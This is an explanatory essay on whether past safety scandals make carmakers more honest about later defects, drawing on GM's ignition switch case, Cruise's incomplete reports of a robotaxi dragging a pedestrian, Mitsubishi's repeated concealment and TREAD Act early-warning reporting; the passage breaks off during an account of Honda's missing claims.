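# Do past safety scandals make companies more honest about later failures?

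## What would count as a company becoming more honest

Companies that make cars, aircraft, medicines and software usually learn about a dangerous fault in a product before anyone else, because they see the test results, complaints and repair bills first. Most governments therefore require companies to report what they learn, and punish those that don't. Sometimes a hidden fault kills people or exposes the data of millions, the truth comes out, and the company pays a large fine, replaces some managers and promises to change. Sooner or later it has another failure. The question is whether it reports that failure sooner and more fully than the last one, or becomes more guarded. Lawmakers face the same question as they write rules on how AI developers must report incidents.

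Being punished for a scandal may make a company more open about later failures, because its managers have seen the consequences of hiding a fault, regulators watch it more closely, and employees who kept quiet the first time are more willing to speak. It could also make the company more guarded. Its lawyers have heard internal emails read out in court, so they review every sentence about a fault, and staff learn to keep their doubts off paper. Managers have also seen how much an admitted fault costs in lawsuits and lost sales. Both can happen at the same company, which may send reports to its regulator faster than before while writing less down.

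Honesty needs a narrow definition to be measurable. A company becomes more honest when it conceals less of what it knows about safety problems. Concealment means knowing of a safety problem that the company must or should report, but not reporting it, reporting it late, or leaving out important information. Motive does not matter under this definition, so a company that conceals less because it fears a second fine has still become more honest.

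### Reports and settlements

A self-report is a company's own notice of a failure to a regulator or the public, whether or not the law requires it. A mandatory report is a self-report that a law or order requires, usually by a deadline.

Large companies usually settle the legal cases that follow a scandal rather than go to trial, and the settlement often changes what they must report afterwards. A consent order is a settlement with a regulator that binds the company to certain duties, often with outside checks. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but drop it later if the company keeps the agreed terms, which may include reporting new violations. Either kind of settlement may require an outside monitor to check that the company complies.

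Until these arrangements expire, a monitor inspects the company, and prosecutors can revive the old charge if the company breaks the agreement. Good reporting during those years is therefore weaker evidence of lasting change than good reporting after monitoring ends.

### What companies must already report

Carmakers that sell in the United States report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). Aircraft makers report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as described in its *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010). Medical device makers report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), and a separate FDA rule covers drugs. For data breaches, the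 main duties come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and, for companies listed in the United States, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| Industry | What the company must report | To whom | How fast | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | Safety-related defects and breaches of federal safety standards | NHTSA | 5 working days | The company determines that the defect affects safety |
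| Aircraft (US) | Failures that led to listed events such as fires or flight-control malfunctions, and defects in delivered products that could lead to them | FAA | 24 hours | The company determines that a reportable failure has occurred |
| Drugs (US) | Serious and unexpected side effects | FDA | 15 calendar days | The company receives the information |
| Medical devices (US) | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if they recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 working days in urgent cases | The company becomes aware of the event |
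| Personal data (EU) | Breaches, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | National data protection authority | 72 hours | The company becomes aware of the breach |
| Cyberattacks on listed companies (US) | Incidents that matter to investors | SEC, in a public filing | 4 business days | The company determines that the incident is material |

The European row may change. In October 2026, member states agreed a position on simpler rules for reporting data and cyber incidents (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate the final law.

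The event that starts the clock, shown in the last column, matters more than the length of the deadline. Under the drug, device and European data rules, the clock starts when the company has the information. Under the other three, it starts when the company reaches a conclusion. A carmaker could receive its first warranty claims, argue internally for two years without telling anyone, decide that the defect affects safety, and still meet the deadline by reporting within five working days of that decision.

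Companies also judge which failures they must report. Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer does not have to report a failure that it traces to improper maintenance, or a defect that it catches before the part leaves its own quality system. For example, it does not have to report an engine that shuts down safely in flight because of poor maintenance, but it must report a nut that cracks under the correct torque because of a hidden flaw. The distinction is sensible, but the manufacturer applies it, so a company that wants to file fewer reports can attribute more failures to maintenance.

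### Why counting reports proves little

A change in the number of faults a company reports after a scandal does not by itself show that the company has become more or less honest. That number depends on how many faults arise, what share of them the company finds, and what share of those it reports, and only the last is a matter of honesty.

Suppose a company's products develop 100 faults in a year, and the company finds 50 and reports 40. After a scandal it tests harder, finds 80 and reports 60. Reports have risen by half, and the public knows more. But the company now withholds 20 known faults instead of 10, and the share it reports has fallen from 80 to 75 per cent. Now suppose instead that the scandal leads to better products. Only 50 faults arise, and the company finds 40 and reports them all. It reports the same number as before the scandal, but it no longer conceals any of the faults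 it finds.

Other things also change the number of reports. A company may sell more cars, or a regulator may widen the definition of a reportable fault. A frightened company may also report every trivial fault, which protects it legally and makes the serious reports harder to pick out. A rise or a fall in reports after a scandal is therefore compatible with either of the two expected answers.

### Four better signs

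Reporting lag, the time between a company learning of a problem and reporting it, is closest to what people mean when they ask whether a company came clean. Car defects are unusually well suited to measuring it because NHTSA requires each defect report to include a chronology of the main events behind the company's decision, with a summary of warranty claims and field reports and the dates they arrived. Anyone can then measure the lag from the first warning instead of from the company's formal decision.

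Lags can still mislead in two ways. First, a lag can be measured only once the fault has come out. Three years after a scandal, any fault the company has learned of since then can show a lag of at most three years, while older faults may show lags of ten, so the company looks quicker even if its behaviour hasn't changed. A fair comparison gives both periods the same number of years for faults to surface. Second, a company can look slower when it is improving. If it goes through its old files after a scandal and reports faults it has known about for a decade, its average lag will jump in the year it starts to behave better.

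It also matters who found the problem first. If the company gives notice before any outside inquiry, that counts in its favour. If a regulator, journalist or university researcher found the problem first, the company either did not know about it or did not disclose it, and investigators have to establish which. A whistleblower, meaning an insider who takes a concealed problem to a regulator, the press or a court, can usually settle this by showing that people in the company knew. The dates also need checking, because a notice filed the day after a reporter's call is still formally a self-report.

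This sign works best within one industry. The FAA often hears of an aircraft fault from several sources, and airlines must separately report each day's listed occurrences within the next 96 hours (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). But a drug side effect that develops slowly may show up only in the maker's own trial data.

Another test is whether later evidence contradicted the company's report. A prompt report can still understate the number of vehicles, omit a death or blame the user. Court documents and official investigations often show, years later, what the company knew when it wrote the report. Leaving out a fact it already had should count against the company, but a correction alone should not. NHTSA requires carmakers to amend key parts of a report, such as which vehicles have the defect, within five working days of getting new information, so a conscientious company will amend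 often.

The strongest sign that a company has become more honest is that it reports problems no one else could have found. Many such reports concern near misses, failures that could have caused serious harm but did not, because these leave no victim to sue and no wreck to examine. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol, and disclosed the finding. Colorado's health department then used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about.

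Fear of getting caught does not easily explain why a company would report a problem that outsiders could not have detected. Such reports are an imperfect measure of honesty, though, because outsiders never learn of the undetectable problems that companies keep to themselves. A company could also volunteer harmless near misses to earn goodwill. Reports that hurt the company, as Coors's did, are stronger evidence.

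### A simple model of the choice to report

A small piece of arithmetic explains why either expectation about scandals could come true. Let C be the cost to the company once a failure is known: the recall, the ordinary fines, the lawsuits, the lost sales. Let S be the added penalty for having concealed it, and let p be the chance that the failure comes out anyway. A company that reports pays C for certain. A company that conceals pays nothing if the secret holds and C + S if it does not, so on average it pays p(C + S). A company that weighs only cost will report when

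C < p(C + S), which is the same as p > C / (C + S).

The table applies the rule to a company before a scandal and to two versions of the same company afterwards.

| Situation | C | S | p | Average cost of concealing | p must exceed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.50 | Conceal |
| After: closer watch, heavier penalty for concealment | 100 | 150 | 0.6 | 150 | 0.40 | Report |
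| After: no closer watch, but failures cost more | 160 | 150 | 0.3 | 93 | 0.52 | Conceal |

In the second row, the scandal has brought inspectors, a monitor and alert journalists, which doubles the chance of discovery. Concealing now costs 150 and reporting costs 100, so the company reports. In the third row, the penalty for concealment has risen just as much, but a hidden fault is no more likely to be discovered. A known failure has also become more expensive, perhaps because juries, customers and investors are harsher on a company that already has a bad name. Reporting costs 160 and concealing costs 93, so the company keeps concealing, and admitting a fault now costs it more than it did before it was punished.

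If lawmakers double both C and S, the company's choice doesn't change, because the ratio C / (C + S) stays the same. Only a rise in S relative to C, or a rise in p, can lead a company to report a fault it would otherwise have hidden. When p is low, S has to be very large. At p = 0.3 and C = 100, the added penalty must exceed 233 before reporting is cheaper than hiding the fault. For a fault that no outsider could find, p is close to zero and no realistic penalty is enough, so a costly report of such a fault is strong evidence of the company's honesty.

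*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the general version of this rule, which covers anyone who causes harm and could report it. In the model, a party that reports pays a sanction r. A party that stays silent is examined with probability p and pays a larger sanction s if the examination exposes it. The party reports when r is no more than p times s. Substituting C for r and C + S for s gives the inequality above.

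Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in how a government could use this to save money on enforcement. If the authority sets r, the sanction for those who report, equal to ps, the expected sanction without reporting, the same people do harm as before. But they now report it, and the authority saves the money it would have spent examining them. With a sanction of 200 and a 0.3 chance of discovery, r would be 60. For a company with a dangerous product, much of C is outside the regulator's control, because the regulator can waive its own fine but not the recall or the lawsuits. How far leniency, a smaller penalty for those who report themselves, can make up for those costs is a question about how to design reporting rules.

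Studies of many firms can test whether real companies follow the arithmetic. But even in theory, the model leaves out two important things.

### Managers with their own interests

Individual managers decide whether a company reports a failure, and they stand to lose different things than the company does. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, mostly assume that firms maximise profit, but they note that this assumption fits publicly held companies less well. Managers of these companies bear much of the cost of policing misconduct and do not directly bear the company's expected liability. By the time a wrong comes to light, the manager responsible may well have retired or moved to another firm.

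In the second row of the table, the company as a whole does better by reporting, but the executive in charge may do better by concealing. Suppose she will lose a bonus worth 10 if she reports the fault now. If she conceals it and it comes out, she will lose 20, but only if she still works there. With a 0.6 chance that it comes out and a 0.5 chance that she is still there, her expected loss from concealing is 0.6 × 0.5 × 20, or 6. That is less than 10, so she conceals the fault, and the company faces an average cost of 150 to spare her the lost bonus.

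Penalties on individuals narrow this gap. The U.S. Code's *Criminal Penalties* (2000) allows up to 15 years in prison for anyone who falsifies or withholds information that NHTSA requires, with the specific intention of misleading the government about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone. The law exempts people who did not know that the violation would lead to such an accident and who correct the report within a reasonable time, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets at 30 calendar days. Because the law requires specific intent, it does not cover many other cases, such as a manager who delays a decision without intending to mislead the government.

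### Firms that do not look

The model starts when a company knows about a failure, but a company can avoid finding out. If knowing about a failure creates a duty to report it, and reporting brings liability, the cheapest course may be not to test, audit or ask.

Arlen (1994) named this problem and proved it mathematically in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. When a company is liable for its employees' wrongdoing whatever precautions it takes, monitoring staff affects its expected fines in two ways. Monitoring lowers them by deterring some wrongdoing, but raises them by making the government more likely to learn of the wrongdoing that still occurs. If the increase is larger than the reduction, the company is better off not monitoring.

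Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company deciding whether to monitor its employees properly. Without monitoring, five employees break the law, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each violation. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. If the fine for each detected violation is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F, without monitoring. With monitoring, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring itself. Monitoring prevents two violations but raises the company's expected costs, and a larger fine widens the gap. Arlen and Kraakman propose a lower penalty for companies that monitored properly.

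Product faults fit Pfaff and Sanchirico's model even better, because in it a company does not know what harm it is causing until it investigates. In an invented example, a factory has a leak that does 100 worth of damage and would cost 60 to repair. The regulator has a 0.5 chance of learning of the leak if the company has investigated, and a 0.2 chance if it has not. A fine of 200 gives a company that knows about the leak a reason to repair it, because the expected fine is 0.5 × 200, or 100, which is more than the repair would cost. But a company that has not investigated expects to pay only 0.2 × 200, or 40. Investigating would cost it the price of the investigation plus 60 for the repair, so it does not investigate, and the leak continues.

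Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution is a higher fine for companies that failed to investigate, 500 in this example. This raises the expected cost of ignorance to 100, so an investigation that costs less than 40 becomes worthwhile. However, they note that a regulator can seldom observe how hard a company looked. Some rules directly require companies to look. Nuclear suppliers in the United States, for example, must adopt procedures for evaluating deviations to identify defects, according to the eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*.

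A company that has stopped looking for safety failures can appear honest. It promptly reports the few it finds, and no document later shows that it knew of more. It conceals nothing by the definition above, because it cannot conceal what it does not know. The evidence against it is that customers, regulators and accident investigators find more of its failures and its own testers find fewer. Anyone who judges a company after a scandal therefore needs to know what it spends on testing and auditing as well as what it reports.

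## General Motors after the ignition switch, and its subsidiary Cruise

General Motors (GM) concealed a deadly ignition switch fault in its small cars, paid $900 million to settle the criminal case and accepted an outside monitor for three years. In October 2023, about five years after the monitoring ended, a driverless taxi operated by its subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, the regulator GM had misled. Investigators later reviewed internal messages in both cases, so it is possible to compare what people at each company knew with what they reported.

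### What GM knew about the switch

The fault was a weak ignition switch. GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of the "run" position, and the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch fell short. GM later admitted, in a statement of facts attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015), that the engineer in charge had written that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and airbags.

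GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion from 2002, the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2004 and several other models. Customers, test drivers and journalists soon reported stalls. GM engineers decided that stalls were not a safety problem and rejected several repairs, including a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Instead, GM sent dealers a bulletin in 2005 about keys that turned by accident. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of it so that NHTSA would not notice. The bulletin offered customers a small insert for the key, and about 430 received one over the next nine years.

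In April 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars but, against GM's normal practice, kept the old part number. So colleagues who later investigated why only the older cars had the fault could not see that the part had changed.

The engineers who dismissed the stalls in 2005 do not seem to have realised that the airbags were also losing power. Outsiders made that connection first, in 2007, when a police officer and a team at Indiana University each examined a Wisconsin crash that had killed two teenagers and concluded that the key's position had disabled the airbags. By early 2011, GM's lawyers, who were handling claims from similar crashes, had noticed that the ignition was often involved. They asked GM's product investigators to look into it, but the investigator assigned did little for more than six months. In spring 2012, engineers visited a scrapyard and measured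 the switches with scales made for weighing fish, which they got from a bait shop. In May they went back with proper equipment and confirmed the cause.

According to prosecutors, GM had five working days to tell NHTSA about the ignition switch defect but took about 20 months. Managers wanted a complete explanation, an affordable repair and enough spare parts before they told anyone. They discussed the switch in separate meetings and kept it from the committees that decided on recalls, which also kept the reporting period from starting.

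Lawyers for a victim's family forced GM to confront the change to the switch. In April 2013, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Georgia, the family's lawyer showed the engineer X-rays of an old switch and a newer one with a visibly longer part inside. GM had denied any relevant change. In June, while managers were still studying the matter, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when the airbag in his 2007 Cobalt failed to open. GM settled the Georgia case for $5 million, and in October the supplier sent documents proving the change. GM decided on a recall on 31 January 2014 and told NHTSA a week later.

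Meanwhile, GM was telling NHTSA that its recalls were getting faster. In November 2013 its managers showed officials a graph in which the average time from identifying a fault to recalling the cars fell from 160 days in 2008 to 84 days in 2012. The ignition switch had been under formal investigation for about 804 days by then, but the average did not include it because GM had not yet recalled the affected cars.

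### The inquiry and the penalties

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His 325-page report covered 11 years of missteps, according to Insurance Journal (2014). He wrote that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that no one could name the person who had made a decision. He found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up and cleared the chief executive, Mary Barra, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Fifteen employees lost their jobs and GM disciplined five more, according to General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014).

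The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* added that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had sent to NHTSA about the recalled cars. If so, GM had been filing its routine reports while withholding information about the defect that explained them.

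NHTSA fined GM $35 million in May 2014, the legal maximum for a related series of violations. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) put the recall at 2,190,934 vehicles, so the fine came to about $16 per vehicle. NHTSA also charged GM $7,000 a day from 4 April for missing the deadline to fully answer questions the agency had sent in March. GM missed that deadline after the recall, while Congress and the press were watching.

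The conditions mattered more than the fine. For a year, GM had to meet NHTSA every month and list every safety issue its investigators were considering. It could no longer delay a recall decision just because it had not found the exact cause or a repair, as it had during the earlier 20-month delay. It also had to protect employees who reported safety concerns. Most of the conditions lasted three years, but the rule against delaying recall decisions and the duty to protect employees had no end date.

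NHTSA released slides from a January 2008 GM training session that listed words engineers should keep out of documents, including "deathtrap" and "widowmaker" but also "problem" and "safety". The slides recommended describing a defective part as one that "does not perform to design". They used two rivals' memos as warnings: one by a DaimlerChrysler manager that had surfaced at a trial, and one in which a Ford engineer had recommended a repair campaign. GM had seen other companies' candid memos become public and taught its own staff to write less candidly, which is good evidence that scandals can make companies more guarded. The training took place six years before GM's own scandal. NHTSA later made GM disavow the advice in future training.

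Missing the five-day deadline was not itself a crime, so in September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with scheming to conceal facts from a regulator. They also charged it with wire fraud, because dealers had sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch under GM safety certificates. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, GM admitted the facts, forfeited $900 million (about $410 for each recalled car) and accepted a monitor. The prosecutors credited GM for its prompt internal investigation and its compensation fund for victims. They charged no individuals (Bloomberg, 2015), although by then the fund had confirmed 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries (IndustryWeek, *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe*, 2015).

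Bart Schwartz, another former prosecutor, was approved as monitor in October 2015, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. General Motors Company* case page. He could read GM's unprivileged files, interview staff and run a confidential phone line, and was to report to prosecutors at least every four months. He reviewed whether GM corrected old statements about safety, whether evidence from lawsuits reached the people who decided on recalls, whether GM followed its own recall process, and how it handled known defects in used cars. He had no authority to judge whether GM's decisions about what to report to NHTSA were correct.

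### GM after 2014

Barra called GM's response "unprecedented in terms of candor" in General Motors' *GM Reaches Agreement with U.S. Attorney's Office* (2015). Some evidence supports her. In April 2014 GM launched Speak Up for Safety, a programme that let employees report suspected hazards directly, and NHTSA's order then required the company to keep and strengthen such a channel. GM also recalled far more cars than ever before. The Gentleman Racer, a car blog, counted 29 further recalls covering 15.8 million vehicles in North America within months of the first. By the end of the year GM had announced 84 recalls covering about 30 million vehicles worldwide.

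Many of these faults were old. On 30 June 2014 alone, GM recalled about 8.4 million cars, more than a quarter of the year's total. Most had ignition keys that could turn by accident, and some dated from the 1997 model year. Recalling cars for old faults lengthened GM's average lag but reduced what it was concealing, so the 2014 recalls do count in its favour. They count for less than their number suggests, because NHTSA was seeing a monthly list of GM's open investigations and would probably have asked about many of the same faults. In the simple model of reporting, the chance of discovery had risen sharply.

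GM's recalls fell back after 2014, and the monitor's term ended in 2018. The lower totals would not show that the change lasted, because GM had cleared its backlog. A shorter average lag since then would not show it either, because an average, like the one in GM's 2013 graph, omits any faults still held back.

GM's conduct over Takata airbags is harder to classify. Heat and humidity break down the propellant in some Takata inflators, which can then explode and spray metal at the people in the car. In 2016, with the monitor in place, GM asked NHTSA to exempt its large pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles from the recall. It argued that their inflators had a different design and that none had ruptured in use. It filed more petitions as the recall widened, and ran ageing tests in the meantime. NHTSA rejected the petitions in November 2020, and GM had to recall 5.9 million vehicles in the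 United States.

Critics could say GM was repeating its old behavior, since it again wanted more study before it paid for a repair. But NHTSA knew of the defect, had GM's arguments in writing and could deny the petitions at any time. Although drivers kept the inflators for four more years, GM concealed nothing in filing the petitions. The episode shows that a company can become more open about a fault and still resist paying to fix it.

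### The crash in San Francisco

GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2013, while its monitor was at work, and by 2023 owned about 79 per cent of it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her. The Cruise car then tried to pull over instead of staying put, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

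Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what officials had been told. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) filed their report with a California regulator. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise director posted in a channel with 77 colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting where the movement was discussed. At 6:45 a.m. the senior leaders also discussed it and decided not to correct what they had told the press.

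The table gives Quinn Emanuel's account of what Cruise then told people outside the company.

| When | Who | What Cruise showed or filed | Did Cruise describe the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Reporters | A 21-second clip ending at the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped at once | No |
| 3 October, 9:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | The full 45-second video, over a poor connection | No |
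| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The full video, which kept freezing; Cruise sent a copy at 1:40 p.m. | No |
| 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, over a poor connection; DMV officials say the footage ended at the car's first stop | No |
| 3 October | City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, without connection problems | Yes, according to Cruise staff |
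| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | The written report due within one day | No |
| 10 October | NHTSA | The ten-day report, stating that there were no updates | No |
| 3 November | NHTSA | The 30-day report | Yes |

In a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. The team still decided to play the video and wait for questions. No one asked about the dragging, and Cruise did not raise it. Some staff who briefed officials first learned of it "on the fly", while the video played, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Others knew beforehand, and two interviewees told Quinn Emanuel that someone at the DMV meeting was relieved afterwards that the officials had missed the dragging.

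The public learned of the dragging on 6 October, when *Forbes* quoted a city politician. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, partly because it judged the cars unsafe around pedestrians and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Cruise said it had done so "proactively". The chief executive and other senior managers left, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its workforce, as Fortune (2024) reported.

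### Why Cruise left out the dragging

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators at Cruise. Early news stories had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and executives became fixated on showing that the Nissan had caused it. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead officials, because Cruise had tried to show them the whole video.

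That explanation fits the meetings better than the written reports, which a bad connection could not have affected. NHTSA's rules called for a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave the job to a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging. He needed approval from two people, one of whom was the lawyer who had called the dragging the biggest issue, and he sent her the draft that same morning. No one discussed adding the dragging to the report. For the ten-day report, Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything had changed.

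Cruise paid for the investigation, and the lawyers who conducted it did not interview any of the regulators. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports, under a consent order that required closer reporting on its operations. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

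The ignition case had gone the same way. In 2014 Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, but a year later GM admitted that a manager had worded a bulletin to escape NHTSA's notice and that staff had kept the switch out of the normal recall process. Both companies published harsh accounts of their own incompetence, but were plainer about intent in their admissions to prosecutors, who could bring charges.

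### Whether GM's lessons reached Cruise

Cruise reported far faster than GM, giving NHTSA the complete video about ten hours after the first internal message about the dragging, whereas GM had taken 20 months to report its defect. But Cruise did not describe the dragging to the public for three weeks, or to NHTSA in writing for a month. It had known about the dragging before any regulator, yet a politician and a reporter made it public. Cruise's own files also contradicted its reports. It told reporters that the car had stopped at once after its leaders knew otherwise, and it told NHTSA on 10 October that it had no updates.

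Reporting a failure that no one else could have found is the hardest test of a company's honesty, and the Cruise case offers no evidence of such openness. By the time Cruise's 30-day report mentioned the dragging, NHTSA had held the video for a month and California had suspended the company's permits.

GM did press for that disclosure. It urged Cruise's chief legal officer to review the earlier reports, and pressed again when a Cruise lawyer thought the addition unnecessary. People at GM evidently understood what a regulator expected. But by then the facts were already out and concealment could gain nothing, so this is only weak evidence that GM would have been as frank on the first morning.

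Quinn Emanuel noted that Cruise largely operated independently of GM. The reforms of 2014 and 2015 were also designed for a different failure. At GM, knowledge of the defect had stayed among engineers and claims lawyers in the lower ranks, so NHTSA and the prosecutors demanded faster committees and safer ways for employees to speak up. At Cruise, one engineer raised the dragging in the middle of the night, and others asked the leaders that day whether to ground the fleet until they had a software fix. The leaders had the facts within three hours and chose not to volunteer them, so a hotline to the top would have changed little.

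After the suspension, GM sent its own people to Cruise, including Craig Glidden, who became Cruise's president. In 2015, when he was GM's general counsel, its board had authorised him to sign the agreement with prosecutors over the ignition switch. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before there was another serious crash from which to judge whether the people it sent had made Cruise more open.

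## Mitsubishi Motors, Fiat Chrysler and Ford after penalties for hidden or late recalls

Mitsubishi Motors, Fiat Chrysler and Ford each paid a penalty for hiding safety problems or handling recalls badly, and then behaved very differently. Mitsubishi kept further defects hidden and later admitted to falsifying test data. About two months after its settlement, Fiat Chrysler admitted that it had been leaving deaths and injuries out of its reports to NHTSA since 2003. Ford issued more recalls in one year than any carmaker before it.

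### Three admissions at Mitsubishi

Mitsubishi misled Japan's transport ministry in all three of its scandals.

| Year of admission | What Mitsubishi had hidden | Who exposed it | Penalty | Reforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | More than 20 years of customer complaints | An anonymous tipster; ministry inspectors then found files in a staff locker room | Fines of a few million yen (tens of thousands of dollars); the president resigned | A reorganised quality department with outside advisers |
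| 2004 | Defects in truck wheel hubs and clutch housings, linked to two deaths, and further defects in cars | Police investigating the deaths | A fine of 200,000 yen (about $2,000) for a false report to the ministry; suspended prison sentences for former executives | A review of old defect records and an ethics committee of outsiders |
| 2016 | False fuel-economy data for about 625,000 minicars, and improper test methods since 1991 | Nissan, which sold most of the minicars under its own name and tested them itself | About 480 million yen ($4 million) for misleading advertising; the president resigned | Nissan bought 34 per cent of the company, and a former Nissan executive took over product development |

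Before 2000, Mitsubishi's staff sorted complaints into two sets. They showed one to ministry inspectors and marked the other with an H, for the Japanese word for "secret". Dealers quietly repaired many of the faults in the secret set when customers brought their cars in, which let the company avoid a public recall. After the secret files became public, Mitsubishi recalled more than 600,000 vehicles.

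The reforms of 2000 failed mainly because Mitsubishi did not disclose all its defects. It reviewed complaints from roughly the previous two years and did not address older defects, including some in its trucks that its engineers had known about since the 1990s. In January 2002 a wheel came off a Mitsubishi truck in Yokohama and killed a woman walking with her two young sons. Wheel hubs had broken on these trucks before, but Mitsubishi told the ministry that the owners had maintained them badly. That October a truck driver died after his clutch housing broke and his brakes failed. In 2008 a court in Yokohama convicted the former president, Katsuhiko Kawasoe, and three colleagues of negligence over the driver's death. Full disclosure in 2000 might well have prevented it.

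The courts added almost no penalty for the concealment itself. A fine of 200,000 yen would not deter a company from hiding a defect that would cost billions of yen to repair. Customers and shareholders punished Mitsubishi much harder, but only for what the police had already uncovered. Its sales in Japan collapsed in 2004, and DaimlerChrysler, then its largest shareholder, refused to put in more money.

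The 2016 scandal concerned fuel economy, so it falls outside the narrow meaning of concealment, but it is relevant to whether the company's habits had changed. Laboratories measure fuel economy by running a car on rollers set to imitate the drag of air and tyres. Mitsubishi calculated that drag by timing how fast a car slowed when coasting on a track, and the ministry accepted the company's figure. Mitsubishi's engineers used a quicker method than the law prescribed, and for the minicars they also chose drag figures that were too low, which made the cars look more economical.

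In August 2016, outside investigators led by a former prosecutor reported on why nobody had stopped Mitsubishi's improper fuel-economy tests. Managers had raised the fuel-economy target for one minicar five times during its development and left a small test group to work out how to reach it. In 2005 a new employee said at an internal presentation that the company should use the legal method, but nothing changed. In 2011 some staff mentioned falsified test data in a company-wide compliance survey, and managers did not pursue it. So the reforms of 2004 did get some employees to speak up, but the managers who received the warnings also needed the targets met, and no one outside the company saw the survey answers.

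Mitsubishi did not change its behaviour even while the scandal was in the news. When it retested its other models in spring 2016, its staff again broke from the official procedure and kept the more favourable results. The ministry discovered this because it had stopped relying on Mitsubishi's figures and run its own tests, in which eight more models fell short of their advertised fuel economy.

### Early-warning reports and Honda's missing claims

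A carmaker that hides complaints in the United States breaks the TREAD Act, which Congress passed in 2000 after fatal crashes of Ford Explorers with Firestone tyres. Under the act's early-warning system, large carmakers must send NHTSA a report every quarter, according to NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015). The report covers production numbers, each incident in which a vehicle allegedly caused a death or injury, and the number of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, which are accounts of faults from the carmaker's own staff and dealers. The carmaker must also send copies of certain field reports.

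Carmakers file a recall notice after deciding that a defect affects safety, but they must include a death claim in their next quarterly early-warning report whether or not they believe the claim.

But the reports are too coarse to identify most faults. *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine*, by the car safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, explains that carmakers sort incidents into broad categories such as "airbags", so an investigator cannot tell an airbag that failed to open from one that opened by accident. Carmakers also don't have to report incidents in vehicles more than ten years old. NHTSA keeps much of the data confidential, including warranty claims and consumer complaints. By October 2011 the agency had used early-warning data in 225 investigations, but the data alone had prompted only 68 of them. Its chief counsel told a conference of defence lawyers that the system was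 "not early" and sometimes "not a great warning".

Safety Research & Strategies also found no robust process for checking whether carmakers reported everything. Ferrari failed to report any claims for a decade, until Congress noticed. A gap could easily last even after NHTSA had seen it, as happened with Honda. In late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA employees noticed that a spreadsheet Honda had supplied about exploding Takata airbags listed about half a dozen deaths and injuries that they could not find in Honda's early-warning reports. They asked a Honda manager, who said that two of the cars were too old to count and promised to get back to them about the rest. According to an audit by Honda's law firm, he never did, and NHTSA apparently did not ask again.

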